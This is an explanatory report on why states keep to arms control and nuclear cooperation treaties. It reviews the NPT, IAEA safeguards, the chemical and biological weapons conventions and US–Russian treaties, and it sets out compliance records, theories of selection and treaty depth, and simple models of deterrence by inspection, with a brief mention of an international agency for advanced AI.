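# Why states keep to arms control and nuclear cooperation treaties, and what carries over to AI

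## The treaties, their members and their record

Arms control treaties limit the weapons that states build, test, keep or use. Nuclear cooperation treaties open a country's civilian nuclear industry to outside inspectors, usually in exchange for fuel, equipment or technical help. States have made several dozen of these treaties since the 1950s, and almost every country belongs to at least four.

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at Longview Philanthropy, writes in the magazine Asterisk that most classified and academic forecasts from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable. Today nine countries have the bomb, and only one state has ever announced that it was leaving the global treaty against its spread. But several members of the global treaties cheated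 for years before anyone caught them, and most of the major arms agreements between Washington and Moscow have ended.

International relations scholars have long asked why most states keep to arms control and nuclear cooperation treaties and why some do not. The question now also interests people who want an international agreement on advanced AI. In 2023 the founders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", referring to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. Whether the comparison is useful depends on why states have kept to the nuclear treaties.

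A state normally signs a treaty and then ratifies it, which makes the treaty binding on that state. In this report, adherence covers joining a treaty, staying in it and keeping its rules. Compliance is narrower and means behaving as a treaty requires, for whatever reason. Verification is any process the parties use to check that others are keeping an agreement.

### What members give up and what they get

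The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) entered into force in 1957. It created the agency to spread peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody turns it to military ends. Members get technical help with reactors, medicine and agriculture, and accept inspection of the projects the agency supports. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* lists 181 member states in December 2025, about 2,500 employees and a Board of Governors with 35 seats. The agency's checks are called safeguards. Inspectors audit the records of nuclear material, measure the material itself, and monitor it between visits with cameras and seals. Their benchmark is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA assumes a state could make a first bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

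Six West European states signed the Euratom treaty in 1957. Its members put their civilian nuclear material under the community's inspectors and get a common market in nuclear fuel and equipment. The Antarctic Treaty (1959) bans military activity and nuclear explosions in Antarctica. Members with territorial claims agree to freeze them, all members may do research, and the leading members may inspect any station at any time.

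The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) ended its members' nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left them free to test underground. In return, they got less radioactive fallout, and each superpower got the same restraint from the other. The treaty has no inspectors. Its members check compliance by national technical means, which are their own satellites, air samplers and other remote instruments.

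All but five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT, 1968) forgo nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapon. Its members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, and they gain a right to share in peaceful biology. They have never agreed on an inspectorate.

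The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, also made a series of treaties with each other. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. START (1991), the Moscow Treaty (2002) and New START (2010) cut long-range nuclear arms. Each side received a limit on the other's arsenal and, in the later treaties, data and inspections to verify it. New START expired in February 2026.

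The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) requires far more of its members than the Biological Weapons Convention does. Members must destroy their chemical weapons and production plants in front of inspectors from the Hague-based Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and open their chemical industries to routine visits. Any member may also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a place where it accuses another member of cheating. Members can trade with one another in chemicals that non-members find hard to buy, and can call for help after a chemical attack.

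The Ottawa treaty of 1997, formally the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, bans the production, use, storage and transfer of anti-personnel landmines that the victim sets off. Members with mined land get help clearing it and treating the injured. The treaty's members have destroyed over 53 million mines, according to the convention's own figures.

### The bargain in the NPT

The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five that qualify are the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Any other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so India, Pakistan and Israel would have to disarm first, as South Africa did before joining in 1991.

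Non-nuclear members of the NPT promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits better-equipped members to help them develop it. Article VI obliges all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament. Article X, the withdrawal clause, requires a member that wants to leave to give three months' notice and explain its reasons to the UN Security Council.

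The treaty binds the non-nuclear states more firmly than the nuclear-weapon states, and an Argentine ambassador called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Safeguards are specific and began at once, whereas the disarmament commitment in Article VI has no timetable, inspector or penalty. Kutchesfahani (2018), in *The NPT at 50*, traces this vagueness to the negotiations, in which most of the nuclear-weapon states rejected every proposal with specific measures or deadlines until Mexico offered the "good faith" wording as a compromise. The non-nuclear states also wanted guarantees against nuclear attack, but the treaty contains none.

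Kutchesfahani gives the NPT part of the credit for an 85 percent fall in the world's nuclear stockpile from a peak of about 64,000 weapons. The timing does not support that argument, because the total began to fall only in 1988, eighteen years after the treaty entered into force, when the Cold War was ending and the INF Treaty had just taken effect. There is a better case that the NPT kept some states from ever building a bomb, but it is hard to know how many would have built one without it.

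### Who belongs

Late in 2026 the membership and record of these treaties stood roughly as follows.

| Treaty | Members | Who checks | Serious breaches, and who says so | Withdrawals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute (1957) | 181 | IAEA | Safeguards breaches appear under the NPT | North Korea (1994); three others left and later returned |
| Euratom (1957) | 27 | European Commission inspectors, alongside the IAEA | None | United Kingdom (2020) |
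| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | about 58 | Observers from member states | None | None |
| Partial Test Ban (1963) | about 125 | National technical means | No banned test; some underground tests leaked debris abroad | None |
| NPT (1968) | 190 or 191 | IAEA | Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran, Syria (IAEA Board) | North Korea (2003, disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | about 189 | Nobody | Soviet Union, the largest case (Russia has admitted it) | None |
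| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties (from 1972) | 2 | National technical means; inspectors in the later treaties | Soviet Union under the ABM Treaty (admitted); Russia under the INF Treaty (US finding, denied) | United States, from the ABM Treaty (2002) and the INF Treaty (2019) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | 193 | OPCW | Syria (OPCW); Russia (US finding, denied) | None |
| Ottawa treaty (1997) | about 161 | Members' own reports | Yemen (admitted) | Five (2025–26) |

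Kutchesfahani counts 190 signatories to the NPT and Robichaud 191. Both numbers are in common use because North Korea's status is unresolved. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before the three-month notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving with immediate effect, arguing that only one day of the original notice remained. The other members have never ruled on whether this met the withdrawal terms in Article X. The United Nations still lists North Korea, which makes the total 191, or 190 if the withdrawal is treated as valid.

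The IAEA also applied safeguards in 190 states during 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, but this is a different group of 190. It excludes North Korea, where the agency has no inspectors, and includes India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the NPT but let the agency inspect particular plants.

The number of parties to the Ottawa treaty is also changing. It was 166 before the recent exits, according to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025. The mine-clearance charity MAG gave 10 January 2026 as the date for Finland's exit and 20 February 2026 for Poland's.

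### Four things that membership can hide

A treaty's membership list shows which states joined, but not whether they comply, whether they stay, or whether the treaty changed their behavior. The Biological Weapons Convention shows why these four things need to be assessed separately.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, joined at the start and remained a member until the Soviet state dissolved, but it violated the convention throughout by running an offensive biological weapons programme. The United States also joined, stayed and kept no such programme, but President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. Neither case is good evidence that the convention changed what a member did.

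A treaty can appear to restrain its members when the states that joined were already restrained, which researchers call a selection effect. The risk of mistaking this for the treaty's own effect is greatest when the treaty requires little of its members. Researchers use "depth of cooperation" to mean how far states must depart from what they would have done without the agreement. The Antarctic Treaty was shallow because no state had missiles there to remove, while the INF Treaty was deep because it led the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles between them.

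Leaving a treaty is also different from cheating on it. The Baltic states gave six months' notice before they left the Ottawa treaty and remained bound by it until the notice period ended. North Korea broke the NPT while still a member and left ten years after the IAEA reported the violation.

### What the inspectors found

The compliance record looks worse if one counts treaties than if one counts members. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four cases of cheating, from Germany after 1919 to North Korea, and concluded that agreements nobody ever violated "are rare indeed". They concede that a sample of violators is skewed. Still, most of the treaties in the table have been seriously broken by at least one member. Few members, however, are serious violators. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, lists six states that the IAEA had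 found in non-compliance: Iraq (1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). That is about 3 percent, over half a century, of the roughly 182 states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all of a country's nuclear material.

The six cases differ. Iraq and Libya had run secret weapons programmes, and inspectors had missed Iraq's for years. In Romania, a new government disclosed a breach by the old one. Syria's case concerned a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the IAEA later judged was very probably a reactor.

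Iran's case is ongoing. The IAEA's Board of Governors formally found Iran in breach again on 12 June 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*. Reuters' *IAEA board declares Iran in breach of non-proliferation duties, diplomats say* (2025) reports that this was the first such finding against Iran in almost 20 years and that it was based on Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States joined in. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency.

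The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes a further finding in June 2026, over Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to the bombed sites or to report on the material there. On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to send the case to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament were debating in mid-November whether Iran should leave the NPT.

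### Who decides, and what the lists leave out

The IAEA's Board, rather than a court, makes these findings. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) sets out the procedure in five steps. Inspectors report a breach to the IAEA's director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board may then make a formal finding, call on the state to correct the breach, and report it to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Pierre Goldschmidt, who used to run the agency's safeguards department, emphasizes the distinction between the first two steps, in which international civil servants describe what they saw, and the last three, on which 35 governments vote.

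The Board can also report a state to the Security Council months after making a finding against it, which explains why Goldschmidt dates the first finding against Iran to September 2005 and Carlson dates it to 2006. The Board adopted the finding in 2005 but delayed the report until February 2006 while talks continued.

The governments also have no agreed definition of non-compliance to apply. Carlson points out that the term appears in neither the NPT nor the standard safeguards agreement. The agreement does set a usable standard of proof: the Board may act if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". It need not show that a state diverted material to a bomb, which inspectors could seldom prove. Refusing to admit inspectors is therefore itself a breach, though the Board must first give the state every reasonable chance to reassure it.

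The IAEA's Board can decline to find a state in non-compliance even when the state has failed to declare nuclear activities. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in laboratory experiments without telling the agency. Soon afterwards the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare uranium imports, irradiation experiments and parts of two facilities. The Board expressed concern but found neither state in non-compliance. Goldschmidt calls both effectively cases of non-compliance, and thinks political considerations helped South Korea.

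Carlson is more forgiving. He argues that the Board has to ask whether an undeclared activity points towards a weapon, and that poor training, weak regulators and a poor safeguards culture explained the failures in these two countries well enough. He may well be right about the two governments' intentions, but his argument does little to answer Goldschmidt's worry about precedent, because Iran later cited the uneven treatment in its own defence. Inspectors brought more serious failures to the Board than the official list includes.

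The record also leaves out whatever inspectors cannot see. After 1991 the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, including to undeclared sites. Of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements, 137 had a protocol in force in 2024. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 of them. For most other states it could vouch only for the material they had declared, so the absence of a reported violation is weaker evidence that those states complied.

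A finding does not always lead to punishment. The Board reported Libya to the Security Council in 2004 "for information purposes only" and praised its decision to give up its weapons programmes. Within about two years the United States had eased sanctions and taken Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

### The disputes over Russia

The two-party treaties have no equivalent of the IAEA Board, so each government judges the other's compliance. The United States has published its judgements since 1984 in State Department compliance reports. *Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) reviews 35 years of these reports. Christopher Ford was a senior State Department official at the time, and the review presents the US case against Russia.

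Moscow eventually conceded some of the charges. Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted that a radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was "a clear violation" of the ABM Treaty, and by 1991 the Soviet Union was dismantling it. Russia has acknowledged that it inherited the Soviet biological weapons programme. The United States said in 2020 that it still could not confirm that Russia had destroyed what was left of the programme or converted it to peaceful use.

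Other charges remain in dispute. According to Ford, Russia began flight tests of a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. The United States concluded in 2014 that the missile violated the INF Treaty, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied that the missile had the alleged range, and countered that American launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In its reports, the United States also finds Russia in violation of the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which Russia "suspended" in 2007 although the text does not allow suspension.

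Ford reads the record as showing that Moscow cheats more when relations with Washington are bad. Much of the record fits this interpretation, but the treaties on long-range nuclear arms do not fit it well. Ford notes that the reports consistently found Russia in compliance with New START, even in the years when it was testing and deploying the missile that, in the American view, broke the INF Treaty. The State Department did not report Russia out of compliance with New START until January 2023, when the war in Ukraine was under way and Russia was refusing inspections.

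The Biological Weapons Convention is the extreme case of a treaty with no independent body to decide whether a member has broken it. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, China, the United States, Britain and France each hold a veto.

### The chemical stockpiles

The chemical convention offers the clearest physical evidence of compliance in arms control. Eight members declared chemical weapons stocks containing some 72,000 tonnes of agent in all, and OPCW inspectors watched them destroy it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States, the last to finish, in July 2023. Both missed the final deadline of 2012, but because they reported their delays openly and kept destroying their stocks, other members treated them as late rather than as cheating.

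The figure covers only what governments chose to declare. Syria joined in 2013 after a sarin attack near Damascus and handed over about 1,300 tonnes. OPCW investigators later held its air force responsible for sarin and chlorine attacks in 2017 and 2018. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared stock, somebody used a military nerve agent in an attempted assassination in Salisbury, England. A British woman later died from exposure to the agent. Britain and the United States blame Russia, which denies involvement, and Ford quotes the American conclusion that the attack pointed to an undeclared Russian programme.

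### Five families of explanation

Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the research into five camps, which stress national security, international pressure, global norms, treaty-contingent benefits and domestic politics. Herzog's subject is why states join, but the same five explanations can also be applied to why they comply and stay. A government may, however, join for one reason and remain for another.

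National security explanations begin with the threats a state faces. One version holds that governments renounce weapons they had no use for, so treaties change little and members leave when a threat appears, as five neighbours of Russia left the treaty banning landmines. Another holds that rivals would each prefer mutual restraint but fear that the other side will cheat, so a treaty's effect depends heavily on whether inspection can expose cheating in time.

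Those who stress international pressure focus on how powerful states threaten, punish or protect others. They would expect restraint from a country that depends on a great power opposed to its having the weapon, and problems with compliance where a great power shields the offender. They would count the Russian and Chinese votes on Iran in September 2026 as an example of such shielding.

The benefits camp attributes compliance to benefit-sharing, in which a state gets technology, aid, trade or access only if it joins and complies. Benefit-sharing gives a state less reason to comply if it can get the benefit elsewhere or keep it after it starts to cheat.

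The norms camp argues that governments come to see certain weapons as illegitimate, and that a state that breaks a treaty damages its reputation, so others deal with it differently afterwards. Kutchesfahani offers Switzerland as an example. It signed the NPT in 1969 but ratified only in 1977, by which time 99 states had ratified and the norm was strong. But Switzerland had said at the outset that it would wait for others to ratify, which sounds as much like caution about its neighbours as respect for a norm.

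In explanations based on domestic politics, a state's policy depends on parties, parliaments, ministries and industries with something to gain or lose. If these explanations are right, policy should shift when governments change, as it did in Romania.

Herzog stresses that several causes usually work together and that researchers have yet to decide between the rival theories. South Africa shows the difficulty, because all five camps can cite it as evidence. It dismantled six nuclear weapons and joined the NPT as apartheid was ending. Kutchesfahani recounts that F. W. de Klerk, the new president, wanted the country to be a respected member of the international community and wanted sanctions lifted. By then the military threat was also receding as Cuban troops left Angola, and NPT membership opened the way to civilian nuclear trade.

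## The view that states join only what they would do anyway

Sceptics accept that most states keep their treaties, but deny that this shows much. They think compliance is high because treaties require little, or because the states that sign are already willing to comply. Many sceptics are realists, who hold that states act on their security and power whatever they have signed. But the argument does not depend on realism. Its most careful version comes from political scientists who think treaties can change behaviour if somebody is ready to punish cheats.

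### Easy promises

*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) answers scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who held that states comply by default and that punishment matters little. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds few in either, and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But an orchestra that is short of rehearsal time can choose easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. Governments also choose what to promise, and they seldom spend years negotiating a promise they expect to break.

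A compliance rate therefore means little without knowing how deep the treaty is. Nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty, so Downs and colleagues suggest estimating this from the situation at signing or from the earlier trend. By that measure, much of Cold War arms control was shallow. The SALT I interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels and let both sides add missiles on submarines. SALT II (1979), which the US Senate never approved, would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 banned nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, where neither superpower had put any. When the draft appeared in 1969, Time magazine ranked it well below the test ban and the NPT.

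The INF Treaty and START are harder for the sceptics to explain. START cut long-range warheads by about 40 percent, and neither treaty set out penalties for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was turning into a different kind of state, so a comparison with its earlier behaviour exaggerates what the treaties achieved. That is plausible for START, which the two sides signed five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, but weaker for the INF Treaty, which they signed in 1987, when few people expected a collapse. The argument also risks becoming circular if every deep treaty that succeeds is reclassified as shallow.

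### Why deeper treaties need stronger punishment

The theory behind this argument is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a model of two rivals who both gain from restraint but are each tempted to cheat. In every round a state receives R if both comply, T if it cheats while the other complies, and P if neither complies. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. Each state would cheat if there were only one round, but over many rounds each can threaten to respond to the other's cheating. The harshest response within the game is the "grim strategy", in which a state complies until the other side cheats and then never complies again.

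Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. If it always complies, it receives

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If it cheats now, it receives T once and P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δT + δP, which rearranges to

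δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The table applies this formula to a shallow treaty, a deeper one, and the deeper one with sanctions added.

| Treaty | T (cheating) | R (mutual compliance) | P (breakdown) | Lowest δ at which complying pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| Deeper | 9 | 4 | 1 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Deeper, with sanctions | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5/9 ≈ 0.56 |

The deeper treaty is better for both sides, since mutual compliance is worth 4 instead of 3. But it is harder to keep, because the immediate gain from cheating rises from 2 to 5. A government with a δ of 0.6 would keep the shallow treaty and break the deeper one. It would keep the deeper one too if other states added sanctions that lowered its payoff after a breakdown from 1 to 0.

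Downs and colleagues reach the same result in a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent and can agree on a cut of any size. With δ at 0.95, the threat of suspending the deal for two rounds is enough to protect a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent suspension cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent. A punishment is sufficient if the cheat would lose at least as much from it as it would gain by cheating, even if the punishment is unfair or doesn't match the harm to the victim.

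This reasoning applies only where cheating is tempting. Neither the United States nor Russia gains by sabotaging the hotline between them, so that agreement needs no threat of punishment. The calculation also assumes that the other side notices cheating after a single round.

### Do deep treaties carry stronger penalties?

If governments accept this logic, their more demanding treaties should contain stronger penalties. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, reports a test of this on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five were too vague to classify, and ten named specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. Downs and two colleagues scored each agreement for depth and for enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores, where 1 would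 be a perfect match.

Downs calls the measure of depth crude, and one weakness is that it counts how far behaviour changed after states signed, including any change they would have made anyway. Downs and colleagues had warned against this error two years earlier, noting, for example, that most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol.

The correlation also shows only that governments attach penalties to demanding agreements, not that the penalties work. A proper test would compare deep treaties that have penalties with deep treaties that don't, but there are few without them. Downs offers two examples of ambitious but weakly enforced agreements, those of eleven fisheries commissions and the world trade rules before 1995. States often broke them.

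The history of oil pollution from tankers is better evidence, because the problem stayed the same while the enforcement changed. Between 1954 and 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and Downs and colleagues report discharges of three to thirty times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. Detention cost the ship's operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. Downs and colleagues are probably right to give detention much of the credit, but checking a ballast tank in port is also far easier than catching a ship dumping oil in mid-ocean.

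In arms control, their main example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships. They describe it as unusually ambitious and unusually prone to cheating. Two American aircraft carriers each displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20 percent larger than announced. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to the ones it knew about.

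Downs thinks the NPT imposes only "very modest constraints". This is true for a country with no reactors and no enemies, such as Fiji. But every non-nuclear member makes the same promise, and it constrained South Korea much more because South Korea faced a hostile and heavily armed neighbour.

### Willing members

States that would have to change little to comply with a treaty have the least reason to stay out of it, and this alone can produce an excellent compliance record. Suppose the world has 100 states, and 90 of them never wanted a bomb. A treaty bans the bomb, all 90 join, and the other ten stay out and build one. Every member complies and every non-member has a bomb, but the treaty has had no effect, because the 90 members would have gone without one anyway.

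von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, compares the problem to a drug trial in which people choose for themselves whether to take the drug. Her test case is Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). States that accept it promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions, such as imports. The case is useful because the IMF neither rewards states directly for signing nor punishes them for refusing. In yearly data from 1967 to 1997, signatories restricted payments 26 percent of the time and non-signatories 76 percent. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons had adjusted for the differences she could measure between the two groups, and still found that signing made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely.

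Von Stein points out that many states lifted their restrictions before they signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before signing. IMF officials generally urged a government to sign only after it had lifted most of its restrictions. Von Stein therefore used a statistical model that allows for causes nobody can measure, such as political will, which might lead a government both to sign and to comply. By her estimate, selection accounted for between 31 and 95 percent of the apparent effect. Signing still made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a state lifted them, but almost no effect remained after that. She still sees a use for Article VIII, because the effort of qualifying deters governments that do not mean to comply, so others can tell from a signature whom they can trust.

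Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, reply that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. Ratification is politically difficult, so governments that ratify usually intend to comply. Once they have ratified, their reputation is at risk, so they will try harder than a non-member to resist when they are tempted to act against the treaty's terms. The treaty may also cause governments to change their behavior before they sign, if they are preparing for a promise that others will hold them to.

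They also object to von Stein's statistics. Her model includes a variable marking the years after a state signed, which almost perfectly predicts whether the state had signed, and they show that this makes the estimates unreliable. When they reran the model assuming no selection, her estimate rose only from 13 points to 16, so most of the gap between her result and Simmons's must come from other technical choices. They then matched more than 40 signatories with similar non-signatories and found that signing reduced restrictions by 24 points in the following year. But the margin of error ran from 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

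Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalysed the case with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes less rigid assumptions about them. They conclude that both sides were partly right. Signing made restrictions 5.9 percentage points less likely among signatories, and would have made them 10.5 points less likely among non-signatories. The states that stayed out would therefore have had to change more, as von Stein's argument implies. The effect on signatories was small but lasted for a decade.

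This is probably the best of the three estimates, though it too depends on modelling something nobody observed. The size of the effect may not carry over to weapons, because governments can impose or lift currency restrictions quickly and openly, whereas a weapons programme is secret and takes years. The warning against treating the difference between members and non-members as the effect of the treaty does carry over.

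### Allies, geography and cost

Realists can explain why so many real states might resemble the 90 in the example. In their view, a state builds a bomb when it faces a grave threat that it cannot meet in another way. Many countries have harmless neighbours. Others, such as Japan and most members of NATO, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and many more lack the money or skills to build their own. Such states give up very little by joining the NPT. India, Pakistan and Israel, the three nuclear-armed states that never joined, fit this account well. All three had fought wars with their neighbours, and none had a nuclear guarantee that it trusted.

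The order in which countries joined the NPT also fits this view. Potter's 2010 review, *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, singles out a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of when states joined between 1968 and 2000. States in safe surroundings, and those that would have found a bomb difficult or expensive, joined relatively quickly, while those with more to give up tended to join late. Etel Solingen, who studied nine states in East Asia and the Middle East, found that most decisions to remain non-nuclear came before ratification. The political scientist Jacques Hymans attributes the NPT's apparent success mainly to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits".

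Solingen and Hymans doubt that the NPT did much, but they are not realists. Solingen's evidence counts against the realist argument about allies. American or Soviet commitments did not persuade Israel, Pakistan, Iraq or North Korea to give up the bomb. Egypt, Libya, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course for reasons unrelated to the lack of a guarantee. Solingen thinks it mattered more whether a country's rulers wanted foreign trade and investment.

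Potter does not find this evidence conclusive, but he argues that a simple realist theory cannot easily explain why so few states have the bomb. Researchers on a project he led studied 13 countries and expected little proliferation over the following decade, even if Iran left the NPT. No country has built its first bomb in the sixteen years since.

Geography and cost seem to explain more than alliances do. But a realist who can cite threats, allies, money or technology can explain almost any decision after the fact. Lawrence Scheinman, whose work Potter discusses, concluded in 1990 that something other than the NPT could explain nearly every national decision about the bomb. He still thought the treaty necessary for non-proliferation, because it changed the setting in which governments made those decisions.

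### Members that had considered a bomb

Some actual members of the NPT were more interested in nuclear weapons than the 90 states in the example. Potter cites a count by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt of 36 states that have engaged in nuclear weapons activities at some time. Only ten states have built a weapon, so about 26 took some steps towards one without building it.

Sweden had no formal ally and ran a serious nuclear weapons research programme. In 1957 American intelligence analysts expected it to produce its first weapons in about 1961. Switzerland's government declared in 1958 that its army should have nuclear weapons. Swiss voters rejected a ban on them in 1962 and, a year later, a proposal to require a popular vote before the country acquired any. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while its government was secretly working towards a bomb. It gave up the effort under American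 pressure.

These countries disprove the claim that members never had a bomb to give up, but they are weaker evidence that the treaty made them give it up. Sweden had largely turned away from the bomb by the time it signed in 1968, so a sceptic can say that it joined willingly, having decided late. South Korea was not a willing member in this sense, but American pressure alone may explain its restraint. Switzerland kept a small nuclear planning group until 1988, eleven years after it ratified. It never built a weapon, and nobody can say whether it would have built one outside the NPT.

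Another problem for the sceptics is that a state's preferences can change after it joins. Screening picks out governments that are willing at the time, but it cannot ensure that their successors will be. Iran ratified the NPT in 1970, nine years before a revolution replaced its government. In a 2009 article on the same IMF commitment, Grieco, Gelpi and Warren found that compliance depends partly on whether a country's government has moved left or right. If selection fully explained compliance, a member would cheat or leave as soon as a treaty went against its interests and it could do so safely.

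Suppose five of the 90 members in the example come to want a bomb. The treaty restrains three of them and the other two cheat. Compliance falls from 100 to about 98 percent, but the treaty now has an effect, because it has stopped three countries from building a bomb. Members that change their minds are therefore the best test of whether a treaty constrains anyone, and they are also the most likely to break it. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea all pursued weapons after they had joined the NPT. Members that were tempted but held back because of the treaty are much harder to identify, since a government that decides against a bomb has little reason to announce that it wanted one. In Potter's reading of the evidence, the NPT appears both to constrain states and to screen them.

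## The view that inspection makes cheating unprofitable

The case for punishing cheats assumes that somebody notices the cheating. Many arms control negotiators think noticing is the harder part. In their view, a government keeps to a treaty when it expects others to discover a violation in time to respond. If they are right, rivals who distrust each other can still limit their weapons, as long as each can see enough of what the other is doing.

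### The arithmetic of getting caught

Suppose a state gains G if it cheats and gets away with it, and loses L if others catch it. Let p be the chance that they catch it, and count compliance as zero. Cheating then pays only if

(1 − p)G > pL

which rearranges to p < G/(G + L). With G = 10 and L = 30 the threshold is 10/40, so cheating stops paying once p reaches 0.25. Inspectors can therefore miss most violations and still deter them.

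The threshold rises as the prize grows or the penalty shrinks. If a bomb is worth 90 to a government and L is still 30, inspectors need a 75 percent chance of catching it. If other states would do nothing in response, L is zero and even perfect inspection would not deter cheating. The p in the formula is the government's own estimate of its chance of being caught, which may be wrong.

A secret programme with a 10 percent chance of discovery each year has a 41 percent chance of discovery within five years (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). But if the state already has a bomb when others find out, it may keep most of G. *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, therefore names three things that keep an agreement viable: the ability to detect a significant violation, the speed of detection, and the response.

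Inspection can also help when no state wants to cheat. Chayes (2006) writes in *Security in an Age of Anxiety* that verification has two tasks, to deter would-be violators and to reassure states that comply. A government that would rather go without a weapon may still build one if it suspects its neighbour of building one, and inspectors can remove that suspicion.

### How the IAEA checks a country

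Safeguards begin when an NPT member without nuclear weapons declares to the IAEA what nuclear material it has and where. It also sends the design of each plant, including the layout and the routes material takes through it. Inspectors then visit to check that the plant matches the design. An older rule let a state wait to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. The current rule requires the state to report the plant as soon as it decides to build. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state not applying the current rule among those with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement.

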